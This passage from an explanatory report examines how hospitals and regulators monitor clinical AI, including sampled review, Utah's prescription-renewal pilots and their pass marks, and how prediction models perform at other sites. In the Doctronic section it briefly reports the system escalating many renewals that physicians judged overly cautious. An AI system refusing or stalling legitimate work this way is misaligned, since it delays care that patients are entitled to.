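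Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the new version in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), with 103 clinical officers and 9,347 patients in the main analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms or an unplanned transfer to emergency care. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

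In the same trial, expert reviewers rated the notes from a sample of 2,000 consultations and found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool. The trial did not establish any improvement in patients' health.

The experts also rated 1,000 of the tool's outputs that had triggered red alerts, and judged 42 (4.2%) to be somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. This rate can't be compared with the 7.8% in the earlier review, because the reviewers and rating scale were different and the experts saw only cases in which the tool had objected to something. The major concerns in the earlier review were usually that AI Consult had failed to object to a bad plan, and such failures may produce no red alert to review.

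### Draft notes, discharge summaries and scans

Published reviews of other systems are mostly smaller. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024, and physicians evaluated 356 of the drafts (4.7%). *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of research on AI in hospital paperwork, reports that omissions affected 18% of the evaluated notes and invented content affected 11.5%. It also reports that 5.3%, or about 19 notes, contained an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. If those 356 notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error. The pilot was designed to develop a standard questionnaire for this kind of review, so its main practical result was a method that other clinics could use.

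The same review describes a project in which AI cut the median time to write a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. Staff checked 11 summaries for safety and found that nine had at least one error that needed a therapist's attention. With so few summaries, the true share with such errors could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, but even half is too many to send the summaries unread.

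Comparing AI drafts with human notes can change how serious the drafts' errors seem. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the patients affected by the omissions. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant. The fabrication was a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it when they edited the draft, and the least experienced one left it in.

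The city of Moscow has repeatedly tested and monitored AI products for scans. According to *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, early tests of one product found faults in how it labelled and displayed its results, and its accuracy and stability improved over later rounds. Radiologists who used it sent 8,406 pieces of feedback and agreed with it in 79.2% of them. This rate doesn't show whether the radiologist or the product was right in the other fifth. *Approaches to Sampling for Quality Control of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research*, from the same programme, considers using a standard for factory inspection. All the scans a product processes in a given period would form a batch, and inspectors would accept or reject the batch based on a sample.

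*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes failures that no sample of outputs could reveal. The Mayo Clinic runs 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself, more than 10,000 times a week in total, and two of them stopped running. The first stopped because the description attached to a type of MRI scan had changed and the routing software no longer recognised it. A change in the computer systems had cut the second off from its images. Staff noticed because a weekly email showed that the number of runs had dropped to zero. They corrected the routing for the first algorithm and retired the second, since a suitable alternative already existed.

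### A plan to review 20% of responses each week

A trial in Beijing shows how a hospital might decide in advance how to act on errors found in a sample. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) presents the protocol for a chatbot that answers questions from patients who have had a blocked heart artery reopened. The researchers have not reported results. They read all the chatbot's responses every day, and each week two clinical experts independently score a random 20% for accuracy, completeness, safety and clarity. The question-and-answer function is to stop after a single critical error, such as advice to stop taking a blood-thinning drug. It must also stop if similar errors occur three times in a week or if more than 5% of the sampled responses are inaccurate or inappropriate.

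Setting such rules before anyone has a reason to argue about them is useful, but the 5% limit doesn't suit a trial this small. Under the protocol, the chatbot's 43 users are each expected to ask at least one question a week. At that minimum, the experts would score about nine responses, and a single poor one would put the error rate at 11%. The two experts are also expected to reach an agreement of at least 0.80, far above what the doctors achieved in the AI Consult study, although judging a chatbot's answer may be easier than judging a whole consultation.

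### The 10% rule for cervical smears

Laboratories have rechecked samples of their own negative results for decades. A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a screener examines for cancer or changes that could lead to it. Under US rules that followed a 1988 law, a second qualified person must re-examine at least 10% of the smears that a laboratory's screeners have read as negative. The laboratory must choose some of these at random and others from women with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. It must finish the re-examination before reporting the results, so the check can still help the women whose smears it includes.

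Rescreening a random 10% of negative smears can recover at most about a tenth of the missed abnormalities. Suppose screeners read 10,000 smears, 500 of them abnormal, and miss 75. A random tenth of the 9,575 negative results would include seven or eight of the missed cases, and a second screener who noticed 80% would recover six. The other 69 women would be told that their smear was normal. Sampling more smears from high-risk women helps, but only to the extent that the laboratory can identify those women.

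British laboratories adopted rapid review, in which a second screener looks briefly at every negative slide. In an invented example with 75 missed abnormalities, a rapid review that took one minute per slide and caught only 30% of them would find 22 or 23. It would take twice as long as re-examining a random tenth of the slides for five minutes each, but would find almost four times as many. A meta-analysis that Arbyn and Schenck published in 2000 also favoured rapid review of all negative smears over full re-examination of a random 10%. The random sample is still useful for estimating how often a laboratory's negative results are wrong.

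The US rules also require laboratories to re-examine a woman's negative smears from the previous five years when she is found to have a high-grade abnormality or cancer. This can uncover errors that a random sample would almost certainly miss. But a reviewer who knows that the woman later developed cancer may see warning signs in a slide that most screeners would reasonably have passed.

### Peer review in radiology

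Radiologists have long reviewed samples of one another's work. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who opens an older scan for comparison also grades the colleague's report on it. Departments have typically recorded disagreement in only a few per cent of cases. Abujudeh and colleagues reported much higher rates in 2010, after asking three experienced radiologists to reread CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The radiologists had a major disagreement with a colleague's earlier report in 26% of cases and with their own in 32%. These scans are hard to read, and a disagreement isn't always an error, but such a large gap makes it doubtful that routine peer review was catching most problems.

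The low routine figures probably have several causes. The reviewer can see the colleague's report and often knows who wrote it, and a bad grade could damage that person's career. Radiologists with a quota to fill can also choose easy cases. Critics added that the reviews taught people little, because nearly all of them ended in agreement. Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive mistakes and good catches for discussion without grading anyone. This gives them more to learn from but, like reviewing complaints, doesn't produce an error rate.

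Reviewers of AI suggestions may feel some of the same reluctance. If a clinician signed off the output, marking it as wrong also means saying that a colleague missed the error. A hospital could reduce this problem by hiding the clinician's name or by exchanging samples with another hospital.

### Which errors a sample is likely to reveal

The table lists five kinds of error and how likely a sampled review is to reveal each. The ratings in the second column and the suggestions in the third are inferences from the evidence in the last.

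| Type of error | How likely sampled review is to reveal it | What else a hospital needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Very likely, if the reviewers count it as an error | A written standard and some reviewers from outside the team | In AI Consult's advice, Agweyu and colleagues report 115 harmful responses in 1,469; an internal audit that Korom and colleagues describe found none in 99 |
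| Rare and severe | Unlikely | Incident reports, heavier sampling of dangerous groups and limits on use | By calculation, an error in one output in 10,000 has a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,469 |
| Omissions | Fairly likely for a missing fact, if reviewers can see the source; impossible for an output that was never produced | A recording or transcript, and a count of how often the system runs | Six omissions in 50 drafts in the emergency department audit; two algorithms that stopped running, in Cook and colleagues |
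| Confined to a subgroup | Unlikely, unless the hospital oversamples the group | A stratified sample, or exclusion of the group until there is enough evidence | No harmful advice among 14 patients aged 60 or over in the AI Consult review, which allows a true rate of up to 19% |
| Visible only in later outcomes | Very unlikely | Follow-up of patients, preferably with a comparison group, and re-examination of earlier outputs after a bad outcome | Better notes but no clear difference in treatment failure in the trial by Agweyu and colleagues |

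## When can review of every case give way to a sample?

Signing off on every output takes up the time an AI system is supposed to save, so a hospital that starts this way will eventually want to know when it can stop. In Utah's prescribing pilots, the state and the companies agree on a number of cases in advance. Physicians check every prescription until the system has handled that many, and the state then decides whether to allow lighter checking.

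### The phases of the Doctronic pilot

Under the agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed in October 2025, phase one of the Doctronic pilot, the sign-off period, was to end after 250 patients. The state later changed the rule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Accounts of the pilot differ because some describe the original rule and others the current one.

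Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article by the law firm Dinsmore, describes sampling of about 10% starting right after the first 250 renewals in a class. But under the signed agreement, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the system has acted on it, and sampling of 5–10% begins only in phase three. The state's list of later contract changes does not mention this full review, so the requirement presumably still applies.

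Reviewing only 10% of renewals would be a much weaker check. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients has one renewal. If reviewers checked them all and found no serious errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. If they checked a sample of 100 and found none, the limit would be 3%.

Counting by group improves on the original rule, under which 250 patients who mostly took blood pressure tablets could have moved blood thinners to phase two as well. But a group can still contain very different drugs. The signed agreement's list puts low-dose aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban. If the state uses those classes as its groups, renewals of aspirin, the safer drug, could count towards moving the riskier two to phase two. A given number of prescriptions also provides less information than the same number of patients, because one mistake about a patient's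 medical history could affect all of that patient's prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

Doctronic's signed agreement requires the company to measure, among other things, the share of requests its system approves and the share of the system's decisions that physicians agree with, but it sets no pass mark for either. Under the state's general guidance, a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before its review becomes lighter, and missing a benchmark stops it from advancing. For Doctronic, the decision to lighten review seems to rest on the office's judgement.

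The pilot was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and it can continue after that only if the office grants an extension.

### Pass marks in the later pilots

Utah's later agreements do include numerical thresholds. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests, which physicians review beforehand, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

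Nolla Health's acne app has to pass a different test. Holland & Knight report that before it can advance, physicians must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and it must not miss any "hard stop", a case it should send to a physician immediately because the patient does not qualify for the drug. They also report that two physicians review each prescription in the first phase, while HealthDay mentions only one. The pilot, which covers eight creams and gels, began on 5 October 2026 and was in its first phase when HealthDay described it a month later.

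| Pilot | Physicians review every case beforehand | Physicians review every case afterwards | Later sampling | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No number |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

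The state approved two other pilots in October 2026, and both start with clinicians reviewing the system's work. August AI will renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 medicines, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will check the plans. HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

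### Doctronic's first results

In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, 97% of the recommended renewals were appropriate.

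Having a second physician review only the disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved about six of the other nine. No second physician checked the 91. If one had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86 of the 100. The X-ray audits that recheck only the scans on which the system and the radiologist disagree have the same flaw.

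The lower figure may be too low, because a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was wrong. The first physician may have been too careful in most of those cases, as the second usually thought. But if physicians differ this much, one physician's approval is weak evidence that a renewal was right. The choice of figure could decide whether a system advances. At 91%, Doctronic would fail the pass marks that Utah later set for Nolla and Legion, while at 97% it would meet the agreement rate required of Nolla but not the one required of Legion.

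The system did not recommend renewal in the other 28% of cases. Among those it escalated for clinical reasons, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called the rest overly cautious. If that rate held for all the cases it didn't approve, the first physician agreed with about 85% of its decisions overall. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a needless delay, but the additional approvals would be borderline cases that the version physicians tested would not have approved. The count of 250 should probably start again after such a change, at least for the kinds of cases it affects.

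The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They may have judged the system fairly, but their employer needs high agreement to reach the next phase. At Penda Health, an internal audit found no harmful advice in 99 responses, while outside doctors later found it in 7.8%. The state has started an independent review of Doctronic's results. For Nolla, a physician chosen by the medical licensing board will oversee the reviews, which seems a better arrangement.

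Even independent physicians could miss inappropriate renewals if they saw only what the system had collected. The 97% is the share of renewals that a physician found appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Doctronic checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information such a record may lack, including recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If a patient doesn't mention one of these, the system and the reviewer can both approve a renewal that the patient's own doctor would refuse. Independent review would be more informative if reviewers could see full medical records for at least some patients.

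### What the thresholds can establish

If physicians review 250 cases and find no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be about 1.2%. At 10,000 renewals a month, that would be 120 serious errors a month, and a later sample of 5–10% would include only 6 to 12 of them. An error that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 22% chance of appearing in the first 250 cases and a 71% chance in the first 1,250. The cases that physicians review afterwards therefore provide most of the evidence, though reviewing them does less to protect those patients.

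Nolla's agreement rate will be even less certain. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 89% to 98%. A system with a true rate of 92% would reach 95 or more in about 18% of such tests, and a system with a true rate of 97% would fall short in about 8%. To get good evidence of a true rate above 95%, a state would have to require more than 95 agreements in 100.

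The rule against missed hard stops is less strict than it looks because it applies only to patients who should trigger one. If there are five such patients among the first 100 and the app catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The company could test this separately with invented patients who all have a reason for a hard stop. If the app caught all of 60 such patients, the upper limit would be 5%, although invented patients may describe their conditions more clearly than real ones.

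A high agreement rate can also come from inattentive reviewers. Suppose 5% of a system's renewals are wrong and physicians notice 30% of those, about the same share as in the simulation with drafted messages. If they never object to a correct renewal, they agree with 98.5% of the decisions, and the system passes Legion's first threshold. Physicians who noticed every error would agree with only 95%, and the same system would fail.

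If physicians judged each renewal without seeing the system's answer, they might agree with one another less than 98% of the time, so even a very good system could fail. A more useful rule would compare the system's agreement with physicians to their agreement with each other, and set a separate limit for serious errors. The state could also test the reviewers with planted errors.

### Objections to the pilot

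On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Doctronic's immediate suspension. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision in which a physician may adjust the dose, look for side effects or interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

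In a letter to the board that June, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected more specifically to the planned reduction in review. The College argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe for independent use. It called for independent, peer-reviewed evidence from representative patients, including on whether the system misses important problems or treats some groups worse than others. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewal until that evidence is available. The College also raised concerns about automation bias and about who is responsible when a patient is harmed.

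John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, worried that renewals would start a slippery slope towards diagnosis (quoted in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). Four months later, Utah authorised Nolla to diagnose acne and start treatment. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, defended the choice, saying that acne is very common and comparatively low-risk (KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

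Michelle Mello of Stanford University is more sympathetic to the pilot in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. She notes that it is set to move quickly from having physicians validate the system's actions to being one of medicine's first large deployments of an autonomous system. But she points out that many patients can't easily see a physician, that physicians often aren't paid for renewing prescriptions, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. She concludes that the pilot deserves careful analysis and that critics shouldn't dismiss it out of hand.

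### The state's and the company's replies

The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal. This answers concerns about phase one well, but the board and the College object mainly to the later phases. The office's May memorandum has the same weakness. The office decided that Doctronic need only encourage access to patients' full medical records, partly because a physician reviews every renewal in phase one. That reason no longer applies in phase three, when missing information would matter most.

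The argument based on access is stronger. According to the memorandum, about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement for records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. It also cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost. Renewals by chatbot could prevent only some of those deaths, and the pilot hasn't yet shown that it prevents any.

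The office adds that ordinary renewals are often not thorough. A covering physician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, often for 30 days, based on the pharmacy's own record. The comparison is partly fair, but the office concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient in person and may know them, and that a full medical record helps most with long-term illness. Having independent reviewers judge a sample of ordinary renewals by the same standard as Doctronic's would help, because nobody can say whether 91% is low without knowing how physicians would score.

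The state has also tightened safeguards. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines. In the memorandum, the office proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every refill, start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause denying liability for malpractice. The state's later list of contract changes includes the removal of the two drugs but not the proposed blood thinner rules. Outside evaluators will now examine new proposals, and the medical board has a working group that meets regularly with the office.

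About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. These reports are reassuring about the service as it was then, with a physician approving every prescription, but they don't show how many unsafe renewals would have reached patients without that approval. Outside testers also found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, though the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

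Doctronic's defence, as described in Reason, includes a study of 500 consultations in which its system's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Because the study covered only urgent care, it provides little evidence about renewals for long-term illness, and both of the company's founders are among its authors.

The College's demand for independent evidence seems reasonable, and the state could meet it without stopping the pilot. While a physician still approves every renewal, outside physicians could judge a random sample of those renewals without seeing the system's decision. The results would show how the system might perform alone, before any patient has to rely on it.

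### Choosing case by case

Under Utah's phases, physicians review either every case or a random share. A hospital could instead let the system's confident outputs take effect and defer the uncertain ones to a clinician. If the system's uncertainty predicts errors well, clinicians spend their time on the cases most likely to contain them. Doctronic's system already does something similar when it escalates complex cases.

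It is difficult to find a measure of uncertainty that works and to show that the accepted outputs are accurate enough. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a method for hospitals that run a small language model on their own computers. The model takes a history, orders tests and suggests a diagnosis. Before passing the diagnosis on, the software hides it and the model's reasoning, then asks the same model whether the evidence collected is sufficient to support a diagnosis. Hiding the reasoning prevents a persuasive but wrong explanation from influencing the sufficiency score.

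The model answers on a five-step scale from 0 ("not sufficient at all") to 1 ("fully sufficient"), in intervals of 0.25. The software reads the probability that the model gives to each step, not just the most likely one, and corrects for the model's tendency to favour certain steps when it has no evidence. The score is the average of the step values, weighted by the corrected probabilities. If these were 10% for the middle step, 30% for the next and 60% for the top one, the score would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.875.

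The hospital then runs the system on past cases with known diagnoses and sets the threshold so that about half the cases score above it. Before any diagnosis can pass without review, the accepted half must meet a target of 95% correct. An observed rate of 95% is not enough. The hospital calculates a lower confidence bound, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, and that bound must reach 95%:

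lower bound = [*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) − *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share of accepted cases with a correct diagnosis, *n* is the number of accepted cases and *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound.

The result determines which of three tiers the hospital uses. If the accepted cases pass, the hospital can rely on a single run of the system for each patient. If they fail, it can repeat the whole consultation five times and test whether the cases with consistent answers pass. If those fail too, clinicians review every case. The five-run tier suits work that can wait, such as processing records that staff have already compiled. A clinic with patients waiting would go directly to full review if the single-run cases failed.

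On 551 acute cases, the system's diagnosis was correct 84% of the time overall and 98.9% of the time in the accepted half. That is about 3 errors in 276 accepted cases, which gives a lower bound of roughly 97.3%, so a single run would be enough. On 599 cases of acute abdominal pain, 96.7% of the accepted diagnoses were correct, or about 290 of 300. The lower bound is about 94.5%, just under the target. With five runs the figure rose to 99%, with a lower bound of about 97.5%. (These bounds use all the accepted cases, while the hospital would calculate them from its calibration set.)

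Other groups of cases failed both tests and went to full review. In a collection from many specialties, the small model diagnosed 48% of cases correctly. Liver cancer records without imaging also failed. Repeating a consultation helps when the model's answers vary between similar conditions, but it can't supply a missing scan, and the model may give the same wrong answer all five times. If a department's cases fail, a clinician should review every diagnosis there, which in effect limits the model's use.

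The lower-bound test is stricter than Nolla's pass mark. For 95 agreements in 100 cases, the lower bound is about 90%. For the lower bound to reach 95% with 100 cases, the system would need at least 99 agreements. Utah could adopt a rule like this without changing the rest of its agreements.

But the evidence has limits. All the cases came from existing records, so accepting a diagnosis did not affect any patient's care. One of the two lead authors works for Mindray, a medical equipment company. The same small model that made the diagnoses also checked whether they were correct, although a larger model's checks gave the same result in 99.5% of the acute cases. A 95% target allows one in 20 accepted diagnoses to be wrong, which may be far too many for a condition like appendicitis.

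A hospital that used this method would still need sampled review to detect drift. Clinicians would see the deferred cases anyway, so the hospital should draw its random sample from the accepted ones.

### Monitoring the confidence of closed models

The sufficiency score requires the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. A hospital can read these from an open model running on its own computers, but companies that sell access to closed models often provide few or none of them.

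It could ask the closed model how confident it is, but the answers may be too coarse. When Qiu and colleagues asked their model for a probability, it gave more than 60% of cases either 1.0 or 0.95, so the cutoff for the most confident half fell among cases with the same score. The share of cases the system could accept with 98% accuracy varied from about 40% to 60%, depending on how they broke the ties. Choi and colleagues found that models also tend to be overconfident.

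Repeating the request works with a closed model because the hospital needs only the final answers. In the abdominal pain cases, consistency across five runs was a better guide than the sufficiency score from a single run, but five runs cost about five times as much. The hospital could also pass the evidence collected by a closed model to a small open model, which would calculate the sufficiency score. It would have to calibrate that pairing on its own cases before relying on it.

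Whichever score the hospital uses, it should record it for every output and track it over time. If the share of outputs above the threshold rises from 50% to 65% while the patients stay similar, the supplier may have updated the model. The hospital can check by rerunning a fixed set of old cases and comparing the new scores with the original ones. It also needs to compare the scores with clinicians' verdicts, because accuracy can fall while average confidence stays the same. If 97% of high-confidence outputs were correct at the start and a random sample of 100 such outputs now includes 12 errors, the old threshold is no longer safe.

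### An autonomous product for skin lesions

Some diagnostic products already make decisions without a clinician. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions in patients referred for suspected cancer. At first, dermatologists in the National Health Service (NHS) rechecked lesions it classed as benign, but some hospitals have since allowed it to discharge those patients without that check. In May 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS in England, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

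Suppose 1,000 patients have one lesion each, and 50 of the lesions are cancers. The software detects 48 of the cancers and discharges 500 patients, including the two whose cancers it missed, so 99.6% of its discharges are correct. If dermatologists recheck a random 10% of the discharged patients, they have only about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the missed cancers. The hospital would learn more by also matching all 500 patients against later cancer diagnoses, though the results would take months or years to arrive.

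## To which patients and settings does a model's validation apply?

A hospital that lets software act without a clinician's check relies on tests that someone else ran on other patients. Suppose a manufacturer tested version 3 of a pneumothorax tool in 2023, on adults in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals. Both hospitals had the same make of X-ray machine, and their radiologists used the flags to decide which scans to read first. The results describe how the tool performed under those conditions. A small hospital later runs version 4 on ward patients with portable X-ray machines, and its junior doctors treat patients based on the flags. The patients, setting, equipment, task, users, software version and period are all different. The tool may still work well there, but the manufacturer's figures are weak evidence that it does.

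Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that calling a prediction model "valid" means nothing unless one names the patients and the setting. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates whether a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. Those tests are good evidence for Manchester but of limited value for London. A later test in Australia and New Zealand is weak evidence for either city but would be very useful to a hospital in Sydney. In a targeted validation, researchers first decide where and for whom a hospital would use the model and then look for data that match, instead of testing it on whatever dataset is convenient, as many researchers do.

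Under this approach, Sperrin and colleagues think a separate external test may be unnecessary if developers built the model on a large dataset from the population it is meant for, and corrected for models' tendency to perform better on the data used to build them than on new data.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, they argue that no number of successful tests can show that a model is valid in general, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, and on average 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. For a new group, the 95% prediction interval ran from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a new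 hospital could learn very little from the average.

EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, is an example of how a model's performance can change over time. At the start of a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its discrimination, or how well it ranked patients by risk, stayed about the same, but its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, became much worse. A surgeon who used it only to rank patients might not have noticed, but one who refused to operate above a fixed predicted risk would have turned away patients who had a good chance of surviving.

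### How common the disease is

As in the earlier pneumothorax example, a tool's positive predictive value falls where the disease is rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, the positive predictive value is

sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

The table applies this to a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

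| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (one in five has the disease) | General practice (one in fifty has the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 69% | 16% |
| Share of negative results that are correct | 97.3% | 99.8% |

In the specialist clinic, most alerts are correct. In general practice, there are more than five false alarms for each correct alert. That might be acceptable if an alert leads to a cheap blood test, but not if it leads to a biopsy. For 69% of alerts in general practice to be correct, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.2% while still catching 90% of cases.

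Negative results look more reliable in general practice partly because a patient there already had a 98% chance of being healthy before the test.

### Why sensitivity and specificity change too

The calculation assumes that the tool detects the same share of cases in both places, but the share often differs. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, counting a score of 25 or more as an alert.

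| Age | Hospitalisations with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

Older patients probably have higher scores whether or not they have sepsis, because heart disease, kidney disease and other common conditions also affect pulse, breathing and blood results. The same threshold therefore detects more cases among them but also produces far more false alarms. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet a smaller share of the oldest group's alerts was correct. With a fixed sensitivity and specificity, the formula would predict a larger share.

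The mix of patients also affects discrimination, which researchers usually measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, it was 0.75. A patient with sepsis is much harder to tell from one with severe heart failure than from one with a sprained ankle. A hospital planning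 to use the model only on its wards should therefore not expect an AUROC of 0.89.

Models don't always do worse in specialist hospitals, though. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others.

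A model's accuracy can depend on a hospital's equipment in ways that are hard to see. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the urgency of the request and other details of hospital process, it fell to 0.52. The model seems to have learned a lot about which scanners and requests went with fractures, and it would lose that advantage at a hospital with different scanners.

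The people who enter the data can have a similar effect. In another study of ovarian tumours, the share of patients whom clinicians recorded as taking hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%. Some clinicians asked more carefully than others, and they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. More careful measurement can make a model perform worse if the model was trained on carelessly recorded data.

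### The 2021 test of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built the first version of its sepsis prediction model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published much about its accuracy.

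Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value 12%. (An AUROC of 0.63 doesn't mean the model classified 63% of patients correctly, although some news coverage reported it that way.)

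In 1,000 such hospitalisations, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 23 of them, miss the other 47, and raise about 170 false alarms. The total of roughly 193 alerts is consistent with a MedCity News (2021) report that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients.

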